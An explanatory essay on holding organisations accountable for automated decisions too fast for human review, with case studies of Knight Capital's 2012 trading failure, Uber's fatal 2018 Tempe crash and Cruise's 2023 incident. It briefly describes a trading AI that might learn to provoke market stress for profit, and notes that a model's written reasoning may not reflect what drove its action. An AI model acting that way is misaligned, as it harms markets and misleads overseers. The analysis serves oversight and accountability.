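# Accountability after the fact for AI decisions made too fast for human oversight

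## What accountability means when nobody can watch the decision

High-speed decisions are decisions by automated systems that either take effect before a person could examine them or are made so often that people could check any one of them but not all. When one goes wrong, the organisations behind the system usually point to their records as the way to hold someone to account. These records include logs of what happened and documents about what should have happened.

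On 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo taxi struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, during drop-off hours. The child had run out from behind a double-parked SUV. The car had no safety operator inside, and the child suffered minor injuries (The Washington Times, 2026). Waymo said the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact (quoted in Education Week, 2026). A car braking hard on a dry road loses that much speed in about two-thirds of a second (a rough calculation, not Waymo's figure). Nobody could have reviewed the choice to brake, or how hard, in that time, so any review had to come afterward. Waymo reported the collision the same day to the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA (2026), which opened an inquiry.

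### An actor, a forum and the chance of consequences

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the Dutch public administration scholar Mark Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor, a person or an organisation, is obliged to explain and justify its conduct to the forum, such as a court, an audit office, a parliament or sometimes a journalist. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. People use "accountability" for almost anything good about an organisation, including openness, fairness and even low costs, so Bovens wanted a meaning narrow enough that an observer could check whether accountability was present.

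In practice, accountability runs in stages. The actor first tells the forum what it did and what happened, and after a failure it normally owes an explanation and a justification as well. The forum can then question the actor if the information looks inadequate or the conduct looks illegitimate. Finally, the forum judges the actor's conduct.

Scholars disagree about whether the last part, consequences, belongs in the definition. Some think reporting and debate are enough, but Bovens thinks that without the possibility of a sanction the actor is only volunteering information. He requires only the possibility, so an actor whom the forum clears has still been held to account. The forum does not have to impose the consequences itself. An ombudsman, for example, often cannot punish anyone but can expose a failure to a parliament that can.

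This definition excludes some things that organisations call accountability, such as transparency. A company that published every log it has would still not be accountable in this sense unless a forum with standing to question the company scrutinised them. The definition also excludes advance consultation and policy-making, because accountability concerns past conduct, although Bovens grants that people who expect to answer for their conduct tend to adjust it beforehand.

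A log, a system's automatic record of events as they happen, belongs to the first stage and covers only part of it. A log from the Santa Monica car could show when the sensors picked up the child and when the brakes engaged. Somebody at Waymo has to justify 17 mph as a sensible speed beside double-parked cars near a school.

In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) make the same point about AI agents, which are systems that carry out a task over many steps using tools such as a browser or a terminal. They argue that a log is evidence for the accountability procedure but can't replace it. They note that an agent's tool history may show that it sent a message but not which request authorised that recipient, which policy allowed the message, or who can retract it.

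They also coded 63 public documents about agents, 46 of them research papers, for what a reader could reconstruct from each. Traces of the agent's activity were clearly present in 37 documents, a checkpoint before a consequential action in 6, a way to undo or repair the effects in 2, and a route for an affected person to challenge the action in 1, which was a general paper on contestable AI rather than an account of a working agent. One person did the coding, on documents chosen for their detail. The counts describe only what people publish about agents, not how agents run, since controls that a company keeps private would not show up. The imbalance is still plausible, because researchers have to show what their agent did but seldom have a reason to describe a complaints procedure.

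### Too quick, too many, or out of sight

*The accountability vacuum* (Medsker and Virmani, 2026) names "execution velocity" as one source of the problem, meaning that autonomous systems act faster than human overseers can intercept them. But this kind of speed accounts for only some of the cases.

A system can react too quickly for a human to oversee it, as the braking car does. Andreas Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), gives the example of a computer controlling sixteen lifts in a ninety-floor building, which no human could steer in real time because there is too much to track in too little time.

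A system can also make too many decisions for the available people to review, even when each one is easy to judge. Anyone can tell in a couple of seconds whether an email is spam, but no staff could check every message that a large mail service filters. Matthias discusses a program that looks for cancer cells in biopsy images, meant for places that have no senior pathologist. An expert could confirm each diagnosis, but he points out that nobody would need the machines if there were an expert for each one.

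A system can also run unattended, in many copies at once. A program that indexes web pages need not work especially fast, but it operates beyond what Matthias calls its creator's "observation horizon", so the creator may learn of a fault only much later. If a thousand copies are running, the same fault can occur in a thousand places before anyone complains.

These cases need different remedies. For the lifts and the brakes, people have to use their judgement beforehand, by setting tests and limits. Where there are too many decisions to check, a reviewer can still examine a sample and may find a pattern of errors, but will miss most individual errors. For unattended systems, much depends on the time to stop, which is how long people need to notice a failure, decide to act and halt the system. A fleet of driverless taxis has all of these problems, because each car reacts in fractions of a second,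 makes choices all day, and shares its software with the other cars.

### What each kind of record could prove

Suppose an airline's booking agent cancels the wrong passenger's ticket, the kind of mishap that Shi and DiFranzo worry about. A log entry might show that the agent called the cancellation function for that ticket at 14:02. If the log is sound, the entry proves that the call happened and when. The transcript is a fuller record of one agent's run, with its messages, its tool use and sometimes its written reasoning.

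An audit trail links such entries to other records so that a reviewer can follow a decision from its cause to its effect. Here it would connect the cancellation to the customer's original request, the permissions on the account, the version of the refund policy in force that day and the email sent afterwards. With these records, a reviewer could show who had authorised what, and whether any check ran before the cancellation.

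Governance documents are the written policies, risk assessments, certifications and safety frameworks that set out how an organisation is to control a system. The airline may have a policy that its agent must ask for confirmation before every cancellation. That document proves what the airline committed to, and probably that it knew of the risk, but not that the running software included the confirmation step. A forum still needs the document because it has to judge conduct against some standard, and an organisation would find it hard to dispute a standard based on its own promises.

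A post-incident review examines what happened in a failure, why, and what should change. It can compare the trail with the policy and find the cause, which none of the other records can do alone. How much it proves depends on who conducts it and what they can demand to see. If the airline reviews itself, the result is still the actor's own explanation, however candid. An outside investigator who can question the staff and reject their answers acts as a forum.

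### The responsibility gap

Matthias argued that when a machine learns, there may be nobody whom the forum could fairly blame, even if the forum is powerful and has excellent records. His premise is that people are responsible only for what they control, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose freely among alternatives. With ordinary machines, the operating manual determines who has control. It specifies what the machine will do, and an operator who switches the machine on accepts responsibility for the results as long as it behaves as specified. If it does something else, the manufacturer is responsible. For example, you are at fault if you burn your house down with a candle, but the maker is at fault if the candle explodes.

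A learning machine changes its own rules while in use. Matthias imagines an adaptive lift that leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses a meeting and loses money. The manufacturer can say that the lift had adjusted its own parameters to the building's traffic, and that nobody could have predicted or prevented this particular failure. Some errors are unavoidable because the lift learns by trial and error. If nobody had enough control, it would be unjust to blame anybody, and Matthias calls such cases the responsibility gap. Society could close the gap by giving up such machines, but he considers that unrealistic.

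In a footnote, however, Matthias concedes that the manufacturer might still be responsible for selling lifts of this type without proper warning of the dangers. He treats this as a separate issue, but his critics base more or less their whole case on it.

In *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2014), the ethicist Deborah Johnson distinguishes the decision to put an unpredictable machine into service from the decision to accept that nobody answers for it. The gap argument conflates them, but the first does not force the second. Strict liability already makes people answer for outcomes they could not control, and some of the writers she surveys would hold engineers to account simply as a matter of professional duty. She concludes that whether a gap opens depends on human choices, not on how complex the technology is.

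*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a handbook chapter, disputes the premise that people are responsible only for what they control at the moment of harm. It gives the example of a driver who knows she has epilepsy, has a seizure at the wheel and injures a cyclist. She couldn't control the car at that moment, but the chapter holds her responsible because she knew the risk, weighed it and chose to drive. By the same reasoning, whoever decides to use a self-driving car knows what kinds of accident can happen, if not where or when. The chapter identifies the car's occupant as the most obvious culprit, but this seems wrong for a taxi, where the passenger has little idea of the risks. Under the chapter's own conditions for responsibility (a causal role, a deliberate choice and knowledge of the danger), the company that puts the taxis on the road is a much better candidate.

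This reply looks sound as far as it goes. It shifts attention from a decision that nobody could watch to one that people made slowly, with time to read the test results. Risk assessments and warnings of earlier failures may then matter more than the log of the final second. Medsker and Virmani add that calling a system "autonomous" draws attention away from the choices people made when they set its permissions, designed its training and approved its deployment.

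The chapter admits that there may be a real gap where the consequences were unforeseeable. Even when someone is responsible, it can be very hard to work out who, because an AI system has at least a provider, which develops it and puts it on the market, and a deployer, which uses it, with many people inside each. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands. Forums often deal with it by holding the whole organisation or the person at the top to account. Bovens considers it morally better to judge individuals by what each of them contributed, but the forum then needs much more evidence to establish those contributions.

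Under section 1714.46 of California's civil code, reproduced in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system may not argue in defence that the AI autonomously caused the harm. The provision, which took effect on 1 January 2026 according to the law firm Baker Botts, still allows the defendant to bring evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. Arguments about foreseeability and others' fault depend on records.

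### Five questions for any case

For any failure of a high-speed system, then, there are five things to find out.

1. Was the record complete and unaltered? A tamper-evident log, built so that a reviewer can detect later changes, helps only with the second half. If the system never logged an event, there is nothing to tamper with.
2. Who held it? Usually this is the provider or the deployer, the very actor whose conduct is in question. The speeds quoted for the Santa Monica collision come from Waymo.
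3. Who read it, and when? A warning that someone reads the same afternoon can prevent the next failure. A year later it can only help to explain a series of them.
4. Does it show why the system acted? A list of events often does not. Some models write out reasoning before they answer or act, known as a chain of thought, but it takes further evidence to show that this text reflects what actually produced the action.
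5. Did anyone face consequences? On Bovens's definition it is enough that someone could have. An inquiry that clears everybody still counts, provided that it had the power to find otherwise.

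## Knight Capital's trading failure, 2012

On the morning of 1 August 2012, a server at Knight Capital Americas, a stockbroking firm in Jersey City, New Jersey, began making stock trades that nobody had ordered. Knight took about 45 minutes to stop it and eventually lost more than $460 million. The software followed fixed rules, so Matthias's worry about machines that rewrite their own rules doesn't apply here. Investigators could find out exactly why the server made the trades.

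Knight handled roughly a tenth of all trading in listed US shares at the time, and its automated order router, SMARS, alone accounted for at least one percent of all US trading in those shares. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates brokers, published its findings about the failure in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order that settled its case against the firm.

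### The server that nobody updated

SMARS split a customer's order, known as a parent order, into smaller child orders and sent them to exchanges and other trading venues. For example, it might split an order for 1,000 shares into five orders for 200. The system has to count the shares as trades are completed so that the router stops at 1,000.

An old SMARS function called Power Peg had a counter of this kind. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter to an earlier point in the SMARS code and didn't retest Power Peg. After that change, Power Peg would send child orders without stopping if it was switched on. It stayed off for seven years.

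In July 2012 Knight was preparing for a new New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors' orders, due to start on 1 August. Knight's new code was supposed to replace Power Peg and reused the flag (a yes/no marker on an order) that had once activated the old function. That was safe only if Power Peg was gone from every server. Beginning on 27 July, Knight copied the new code to its eight SMARS servers in stages, but a technician missed one of them. Knight had no rule requiring a second person to check the work, and nobody noticed that a server had been missed.

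When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers processed the new orders correctly. On the eighth server, the flag started Power Peg. That server sent child orders in rapid succession, regardless of how many shares it had already traded. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but it didn't pass this information to SMARS.

SMARS sent millions of child orders to fill 212 customer orders. These produced over 4 million trades, or about 19,000 per customer order, covering more than 397 million shares in 154 stocks. (In its press release about the settlement, the SEC (2013) gave 4 million as the number of orders sent, but in the settlement order it is the number of completed trades.) Knight ended up holding about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks and owing about $3.15 billion of shares in the other 74, which it had sold without owning.

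Knight's technology staff looked for the fault while the system was still connected to the market. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. They may well have suspected it since it was new, but removing it made the problem worse because incoming orders then started Power Peg on those servers too.

Knight's trades changed the prices other traders got, some for the worse and some for the better. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than ten percent while Knight's trades made up over half of the volume.

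### Ninety-seven emails before the market opened

Knight had a warning before the market opened at 9:30. It had also received some orders that morning for pre-market trading, and when SMARS processed them, an internal system began sending automatic error emails to a group of Knight's staff. The first went out at about 8:01, and the system had sent 97 by the opening. The emails named SMARS and described the error as "Power Peg disabled". Power Peg was the function that sent the erroneous orders, but nobody acted on the emails before the opening or used them afterward to work out what was wrong.

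The SEC found that Knight had not designed these messages as alerts and that staff generally didn't review them when they arrived, so it would be unfair to say that staff ignored an alarm. But the messages were accurate, and the earliest came almost an hour and a half before the harm began. More logging would not have helped Knight that morning, because the firm already had the log entry it needed but had assigned nobody to read it.

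The records were much more useful as evidence afterward. The SEC could count the trades, identify the server and trace the defect to a change made seven years earlier. But the trading records mislabeled many of the unintended orders. These were short sales, in which a broker sells shares it doesn't own and must borrow. US rules require brokers to mark such orders as short and to make sure beforehand that they can obtain the shares. Nobody at Knight had decided to make these sales, so nobody had checked, and the orders went out marked as ordinary sales. A record can therefore accurately show what a system sent and still misdescribe it, because the same faulty process produced the order and its label.

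### What the rule required and what Knight had

The SEC adopted a rule for this kind of failure, Rule 15c3-5 (the Market Access Rule), in November 2010, and brokers had to comply with most of it from July 2011. Knight was the first firm the SEC penalised under it.

The rule, *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), applies to brokers with direct access to a market. It mainly requires controls that act before an order leaves the firm. A broker's systems must reject orders that would take a customer or the firm over a preset credit or capital limit. They must also reject orders that appear to have the wrong price or size, or to be duplicates. The broker must manage these controls directly, with a narrow exception for some regulatory checks that it may hand to another broker.

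The rule also requires the broker to keep a written description of its controls and a copy of its supervisory procedures. At least once a year, the broker must follow a written procedure to review whether the controls work, and document the review. Its chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply with the rule.

The SEC found fault with Knight's order checks, its capital limits, the written description of its controls, its reviews and its chief executive's certification. Knight checked orders before they reached SMARS but had almost no checks on the orders SMARS sent out. One control limited an order's price to within 9.5 percent of the current market price, but it didn't cover orders that arrived before the market opened and were meant for the opening auction. All 212 customer orders were of this type.

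The unwanted shares accumulated in an internal account called the 33 Account. Knight had assigned it a $2 million limit, but exceeding the limit triggered no automatic response. The firm's main risk-monitoring tool, PMON, showed positions only after the trades had taken place and relied on a person to watch the screen. It raised no alerts and didn't display the limits, so the person watching had to remember them. When trading was heavy, it also ran late and gave inaccurate figures. Senior staff saw the positions growing at the market open, but the 33 Account combined positions from several sources, and they couldn't quickly identify where these came from. Knight knew how to build a better control, since one of its trading groups had an automatic shutdown for certain strategies when they exceeded their profit and loss limits.

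Knight had plenty of documents about its controls, but they were of little use. Its compliance department began assessing the controls before the rule took effect and concluded that they were good enough. According to the SEC, the assessment consisted largely of listing the existing controls and confirming that they worked as intended. Nobody asked what would happen if SMARS itself malfunctioned. The written description of the controls left out an important trading group in September 2011 and another trading desk in January 2012, and Knight was still adding to it that July. Staff who were supposed to evaluate the controls first had to spend considerable time correcting the description.

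Knight had also had an earlier accident in October 2011, when one of its trading desks kept using test data after a weekend exercise, sent out automatic price quotes based on it on Monday morning, and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system and added an item to a checklist, but didn't ask whether its other systems could also send out mistaken orders. The SEC criticised this habit of preventing only the problem that had just occurred.

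In March 2012, Knight's chief executive signed a certificate stating that the firm had "processes" in place to comply with the rule, but the rule requires a statement that the controls do comply. The SEC accepted that this was a drafting error. The chief executive hadn't noticed it and believed he was certifying compliance, and eight senior employees had signed supporting statements with a similar mistake. The SEC still counted the wording as a violation. Had the lawyers worded the certificate correctly, the chief executive would still have certified, in good faith, controls that could not stop SMARS. He could have known only what the reviews beneath him had found, and none of them had considered that possibility.

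### What the SEC had to prove, and what Knight paid

The legal test was whether Knight's controls were "reasonably designed" to manage the risks of its market access. The SEC did not need to prove that anyone had foreseen the accident, or identify which of the many people involved since 2003 was most to blame. In its view, Knight had been breaking the rule since at least 14 July 2011, more than a year before anything went wrong with SMARS. The SEC called the violations wilful, but in US securities law this means only that a firm knew what it was doing, even if it did not know it was breaking a rule.

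The SEC named only the company as a respondent, which avoids much of what Bovens calls the problem of many hands. The company neither admitted nor denied the findings, accepted a censure and an order not to repeat the violations, and paid a $12 million penalty. It also had to pay for an independent consultant to examine how it wrote and released software and responded to incidents, and it could not dismiss the consultant without the SEC's written approval.

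The $12 million penalty was less than three percent of what Knight had already lost. Knight suffered far more in the market, where its shares lost three-quarters of their value in two days, according to the Associated Press' *Knight Capital will pay $12M for trading glitch* (2013). The rival firm Getco, which had helped to rescue Knight, merged with it in 2013. The penalty went to the US Treasury, so the traders who had received worse prices got nothing from it.

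This met Bovens's definition of accountability, because a forum with legal powers obtained the facts, judged the conduct and imposed consequences. The process took fourteen and a half months for a failure that lasted 45 minutes.

### Six seconds

How quickly would someone have had to act to keep the loss small? Forty-five minutes is 2,700 seconds, so a loss of $460 million works out at an average of

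$460,000,000 ÷ 2,700 ≈ $170,000 per second.

If a firm is willing to lose at most $1 million to a malfunction, the time to stop is

$1,000,000 ÷ $170,000 ≈ 5.9 seconds.

Within those six seconds, someone would have had to notice the problem, decide to act and halt the system. Knight would have lost about $10 million if a fast, decisive team had done this in one minute, and about $51 million if a team had taken five.

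An average rate simplifies the loss considerably. Knight didn't lose money evenly over those 45 minutes, because its final loss depended on the prices at which it sold the unwanted shares. The flow of orders probably also increased after staff removed the new code from the other seven servers. The loss on paper may have been tiny in the first few seconds, so an automatic loss limit might have taken rather longer than six seconds to trip.

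A limit on the size of positions would have been triggered sooner. Knight's unwanted positions, counting both the shares it held and those it owed, came to about $6.65 billion, an average of nearly $2.5 million per second. At that rate it would have passed the $2 million limit on the 33 Account in less than a second. Enforcing such a limit was impossible for a person watching PMON but would have taken only a few lines of software. The SEC suggested an even simpler control, comparing the orders leaving SMARS with those entering it. A safety case for SMARS, meaning a structured argument with evidence that it was acceptably safe to use, would have needed to include a control of this kind.

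People could still have prevented the accident, mostly before the market opened. They had about an hour and a half that morning to read an email, several days in July to check eight servers, and seven years to retest or delete Power Peg.

### The flash crash and the Consolidated Audit Trail

The SEC could reconstruct Knight's failure because it started inside one firm, which had the relevant records and cooperated. The flash crash of 6 May 2010 had been a much harder case for regulators because the orders came from many firms and went to many trading venues. US share indices briefly lost nearly $1 trillion in value within minutes that day, according to CNA's *Wall Street regulator proposes to take control of market surveillance tool*.

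Staff of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures markets, examined the events together. The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* dates their preliminary findings to 18 May and the final report, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), to 30 September. They took 147 days to give a full account of one afternoon's events.

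In his *Statement On CAT Funding* (2023), Gary Gensler, then chair of the SEC, said that regulators did not have consolidated order data readily available during the 2010 flash crash. Individual exchanges kept audit trails, but these differed in format, coverage and accuracy. The SEC proposed Rule 613 three weeks after the crash, well before the final report on it. In July 2012, shortly before Knight's failure, it adopted the rule, which required the exchanges and FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory body, to build the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT).

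The CAT tracks each order for US shares and listed options. Brokers and exchanges report when an order originates, when one firm routes it to another, when the other firm receives it, and any later change, cancellation or trade. Each firm attaches its own identifier to the events it reports. A central system then links these identifiers in what the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) calls a "daisy chain" and gives the chain a single number, so a regulator can follow an order through several firms. Older systems can't do this. For instance, the one regulators still use to request data from brokers covers only completed trades, so it is of little use against a trader who places orders to mislead others and then cancels them.

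The exchanges and FINRA reported the CAT complete only in July 2024, fourteen years after the crash. It took in 154 trillion events that year. The SEC had estimated in 2016 that it would cost about $56 million a year to run, but the initial budget for 2025 was over $248 million.

The CAT has a great advantage over most records that companies offer as evidence of accountability, because a regulator can look up a broker's orders without asking the broker. In a case like Knight's, it could show millions of child orders coming from one firm, but not that a technician had missed a server or that 97 emails went unread, because those facts are in the firm's internal records. To find out why a system sent an order, the SEC would still have to go to the firm.

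Regulators changed the CAT considerably in 2025 and 2026, mostly because of concerns about cost and privacy. In February 2025 the SEC allowed the exchanges and FINRA to stop collecting the names, addresses and birth years of American investors. In January 2026 it made this permanent, extended it to foreign investors and companies, and let the exchanges and FINRA delete the details they already held. Regulators can still use a coded identifier to follow one customer's trading across different brokers, but they have to ask a broker who the customer is. This protects the privacy of millions of people who have done nothing wrong, but adds a step to every investigation in which identity matters.

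Who should pay for the CAT is also disputed. In July 2025 a federal appeals court threw out the cost-sharing arrangement, according to Mondaq's *The CAT’s Ninth Life*. Cost-cutting brought the 2026 budget down to about $156 million, and in April 2026 the SEC asked the public whether it should keep the CAT. On 20 November, the SEC (2026) proposed to repeal Rule 613, take direct control of the system and fund it with money from Congress. Brokers and exchanges would go on reporting substantially the same information. The law firm Katten notes in *Letting the CAT in* that the system currently has 29 owners, which has made it difficult to run. Katten also warns brokers not to expect the costs to disappear, because the SEC recovers its funding through fees on the exchanges and FINRA, which are likely to pass them on. The proposal is open for comment for 60 days after its official publication.

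### The European version

The European Union imposes many of the same requirements as the Market Access Rule through RTS 6 (Commission Delegated Regulation 2017/589), which has applied since January 2018. RTS 6 is part of MiFID II, the EU's main body of law on investment markets, and is more specific than the American rule about what firms must do. They must test a trading algorithm away from the live market before using it, and release it under preset limits. They must have a kill function that can immediately cancel any or all of their outstanding orders. Every year they must assess their own systems and write a validation report, which senior management has to approve.

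RTS 6 requires real-time alerts within five seconds of the event that triggers them. At Knight's average rate of loss, an alert that arrived after five seconds would leave a person less than one of Knight's six seconds to decide and press the button. A kill function cancels only orders that have not yet led to trades, so it could not have undone the millions of Knight's orders that had. RTS 6 also requires a cap on how many times a strategy may execute repeatedly, after which the system must switch itself off until an authorised person turns it back on. This safeguard is less well known but more useful for a failure like Knight's.

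Such rules would be harder to apply to trading systems that learn, because a firm can't fully test behaviour the system hasn't yet learned. In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for risks to the British financial system, raised the concern in *Financial Stability in Focus* that an AI model might learn that market stress is profitable and act to make it more likely, without anyone intending it. A cap on orders or positions would still limit the damage from such a model, but working out afterward why it traded as it did would be much harder than finding Power Peg on the eighth server.

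## Automated car crashes at Uber, Cruise and Tesla

In the Knight case, the SEC acted only against the company. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018, prosecutors instead charged the woman in the driver's seat and found no basis for charging Uber, although investigators had documented serious mistakes by both.

The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with its own experimental driving system. Rafaela Vasquez, 44, was alone in it as the backup driver, responsible for watching the road and taking over if the system went wrong. At 9:58 p.m. the car hit Elaine Herzberg, 49, who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road away from any crosswalk. Herzberg died at the scene.

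### The last 5.6 seconds in Tempe

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Uber gave the agency data from the whole trip, including a playback of what the sensors had picked up. The system first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 350 feet away.

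| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | How the system classified Herzberg | Where it expected her to go |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | No prediction |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Vehicle or unknown object, alternating | Nowhere or along the next lane, alternating |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
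| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object | Nowhere, but partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

The system tracked Herzberg the whole time but never classified her as a pedestrian. Whenever it changed her classification, it discarded her earlier positions. A single position gives no direction of travel, so the software usually predicted that she would stay where she was. When it kept one classification long enough to build up a history, it predicted that she would move along the lane, as vehicles and bicycles normally do. Uber hadn't designed the software to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk, although it trained its drivers to watch for them and its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times.

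The system detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber defined an emergency as a situation that needed braking harder than 7 metres per second squared or a very abrupt increase in braking. It had programmed the system to delay emergency braking for one second while the system checked the hazard and worked out another path or the driver took over. The system did not alert the driver when the delay began. Uber said it had added the delay because false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently when it didn't need to.

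After that second, the system could brake hard only if this would avoid the crash altogether. It was too late to avoid the crash, so 0.2 seconds before impact the system sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. Vasquez took the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

It is tempting to blame the one-second delay, but a rough calculation (not the NTSB's) suggests that removing it would not have been enough. When the delay began, the car was travelling at 19.3 metres per second and had about 22.3 metres to go. If it had immediately braked as hard as Uber allowed, its speed at impact would have been

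√(19.3² − 2 × 7 × 22.3) ≈ 7.8 metres per second,

or about 17 mph. But Uber also limited how quickly the braking could build up, and with that limit the car would still have been going at more than 30 mph. Most of the opportunity had gone in the previous four seconds, while the software kept reclassifying Herzberg.

The Volvo had its own emergency braking, but this switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Uber and Volvo both said the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other, and that the brakes could not prioritise one command over another when they conflicted. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the crash with its own system switched on. The car missed Herzberg in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo was testing its own product and assumed perfect sensors, but Thatcham Research, a British organisation, got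 broadly similar results with a real car and a dummy. When Uber resumed testing nine months after the crash, it had changed its radar frequencies and left Volvo's system on.

### Who answered for Herzberg's death

A camera inside the car recorded Vasquez looking down toward the bottom of the centre console for 34 percent of the time the car was moving. She looked down 23 times in roughly the last three minutes, the last time from about six seconds before impact until about one second before. She told the NTSB that she had been using the tablet on which drivers reported problems with the system, but the tablet's log showed that she hadn't touched it for 19 minutes. Records from a streaming service showed that a television programme was playing on her account throughout the drive.

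Her lawyers later said that the programme was playing on her own phone on the passenger seat, and that she was reading work messages on her Uber phone. The camera's view didn't reach the bottom of the console, so the footage shows where she was looking but not what was on the screen. Either phone would have been a distraction.

The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond in time to prevent the crash. On the dashcam video, Herzberg appears out of the dark only about two seconds before impact. Police went back to the road four days later at the same time of night, and an officer driving the same car at 5 mph could see a colleague standing in for Herzberg from 637 feet away. This was a generous test because the officer was looking for a pedestrian, but NTSB investigators at the site also found the visibility considerably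 better than on the video. Nobody had tampered with the video, but it was misleading because the camera picked up less in the dark than a person could see.

Uber could have found out long before the crash that its drivers were using their phones. It banned phones at the wheel and made using one a firing offence, and every test car had a camera facing the driver. As with Knight's 97 emails, the company had the record it needed but made little use of it. Supervisors rarely looked at the footage, and usually only after someone had reported a possible violation. Even these few checks caught 18 drivers using phones between April 2017 and February 2018. Uber fired nine of them and retrained the other nine. Investigators found no sign that anyone had ever looked at footage of Vasquez, who received a performance award for the last quarter of 2017.

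In the autumn of 2017 Uber had also cut the crew of each test car from two people to one. It said the new tablet made reporting simple enough for the driver to do alone, and the change let it put more cars on the road. After the crash it put the second person back and installed cameras that sound a chime and send a report to a supervisor when the driver looks away for several seconds.

The NTSB found that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the system. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, poor oversight of drivers and failure to guard against their complacency as contributing causes. It also listed Herzberg's crossing the road while impaired by drugs and Arizona's weak supervision of testing. The NTSB, which some people propose as a model for investigating AI incidents, does not assign blame, and federal law bars litigants from using its reports as evidence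 in civil suits for damages. Prosecutors had to decide whether anyone had committed a crime.

The local prosecutor's office had worked with Uber before, so it passed the case to Sheila Polk, the county attorney in Yavapai County. In a short letter, Polk (2019) found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber and returned the case. She also doubted that the video accurately showed the collision, and recommended that an expert work out what the driver should have been able to see. She gave no reasons for clearing Uber, so readers cannot tell what the company had to explain or how she judged it.

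Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. In July 2023, more than five years after the crash, she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation (Newsday, 2023). Uber had settled with Herzberg's family and closed its Arizona testing programme soon after the crash, according to Fortune (2019). In 2020 it announced the sale of its self-driving unit to Aurora.

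### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) argues that people can serve a similar purpose for machines. When a complex automated system fails, blame tends to fall on a human who had limited control over what it did. According to a summary of Elish's work by EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers, this protects the technological system at the expense of the nearest human operator. It can happen by accident, so nobody at Uber had to plan to use Vasquez this way.

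The outcome in Tempe fits this description. Several parties contributed to the death, but the only one convicted of a crime was the safety driver, who was the last line of defence. Uber had written the software, switched off Volvo's automatic emergency braking, removed the second operator from the car and left footage of its drivers unwatched. The people who made those decisions had more time to think than she did.

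It is harder to say that Vasquez had only limited control. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an Arizona State Law Journal article, asks whether it was reasonable to expect her or anyone to respond instantly. Nobody could have responded usefully to an alert that came 0.2 seconds before impact. But Vasquez's job was to watch the road without waiting for an alert, and by the NTSB's figures, ordinary attention would have been enough. She knew Uber banned phones. On her previous lap, she looked down for 26.5 seconds straight on the same stretch of road, which the NTSB called deliberate.

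The best argument in Vasquez's defence comes from research on automation complacency, which finds that people are very bad at watching a machine that hardly ever fails and get worse as it improves. She had completed this route 73 times in autonomous mode. That Uber caught 18 other drivers also suggests that the job itself was part of the problem. This should reduce her blame somewhat but not remove it, because letting one's mind wander is more forgivable than turning to a television programme or a stream of messages. Elish's idea works better here as a criticism of the prosecutors for stopping at Vasquez than as a defence of her.

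### What Cruise told regulators

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), ran driverless taxis in San Francisco, so there was no driver to blame. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car ran over her and stopped. It then misclassified the accident as a side-impact collision and pulled over with her trapped underneath, dragging her 20 feet and severely injuring her.

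That night, Cruise staff and contractors took more than 100 photos and videos at the scene, and one of them reported blood and pieces of skin on the ground, according to Insurance Journal's *GM's Cruise Owns Up to Robotaxi Mess in Hopes of Returning to Roads* (2024). Cruise also had video from the car. Yet in its early messages to some regulators, it said only that the car had stopped after hitting the woman, according to Fortune (2024), which cited documents that Bloomberg News had reviewed.

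On 3 October Cruise briefed officials, including some from NHTSA and the San Francisco mayor's office. It played, or tried to play, a 45-second video of the whole event. Poor internet connections stopped some officials from seeing the dragging, and nobody from Cruise mentioned it aloud. On 24 October California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's permit to run cars without drivers. The DMV said that Cruise had failed to disclose the car's second movement and had shown it a video that ended too early, according to software engineer Luu's long abridgement of the company's own inquiry.

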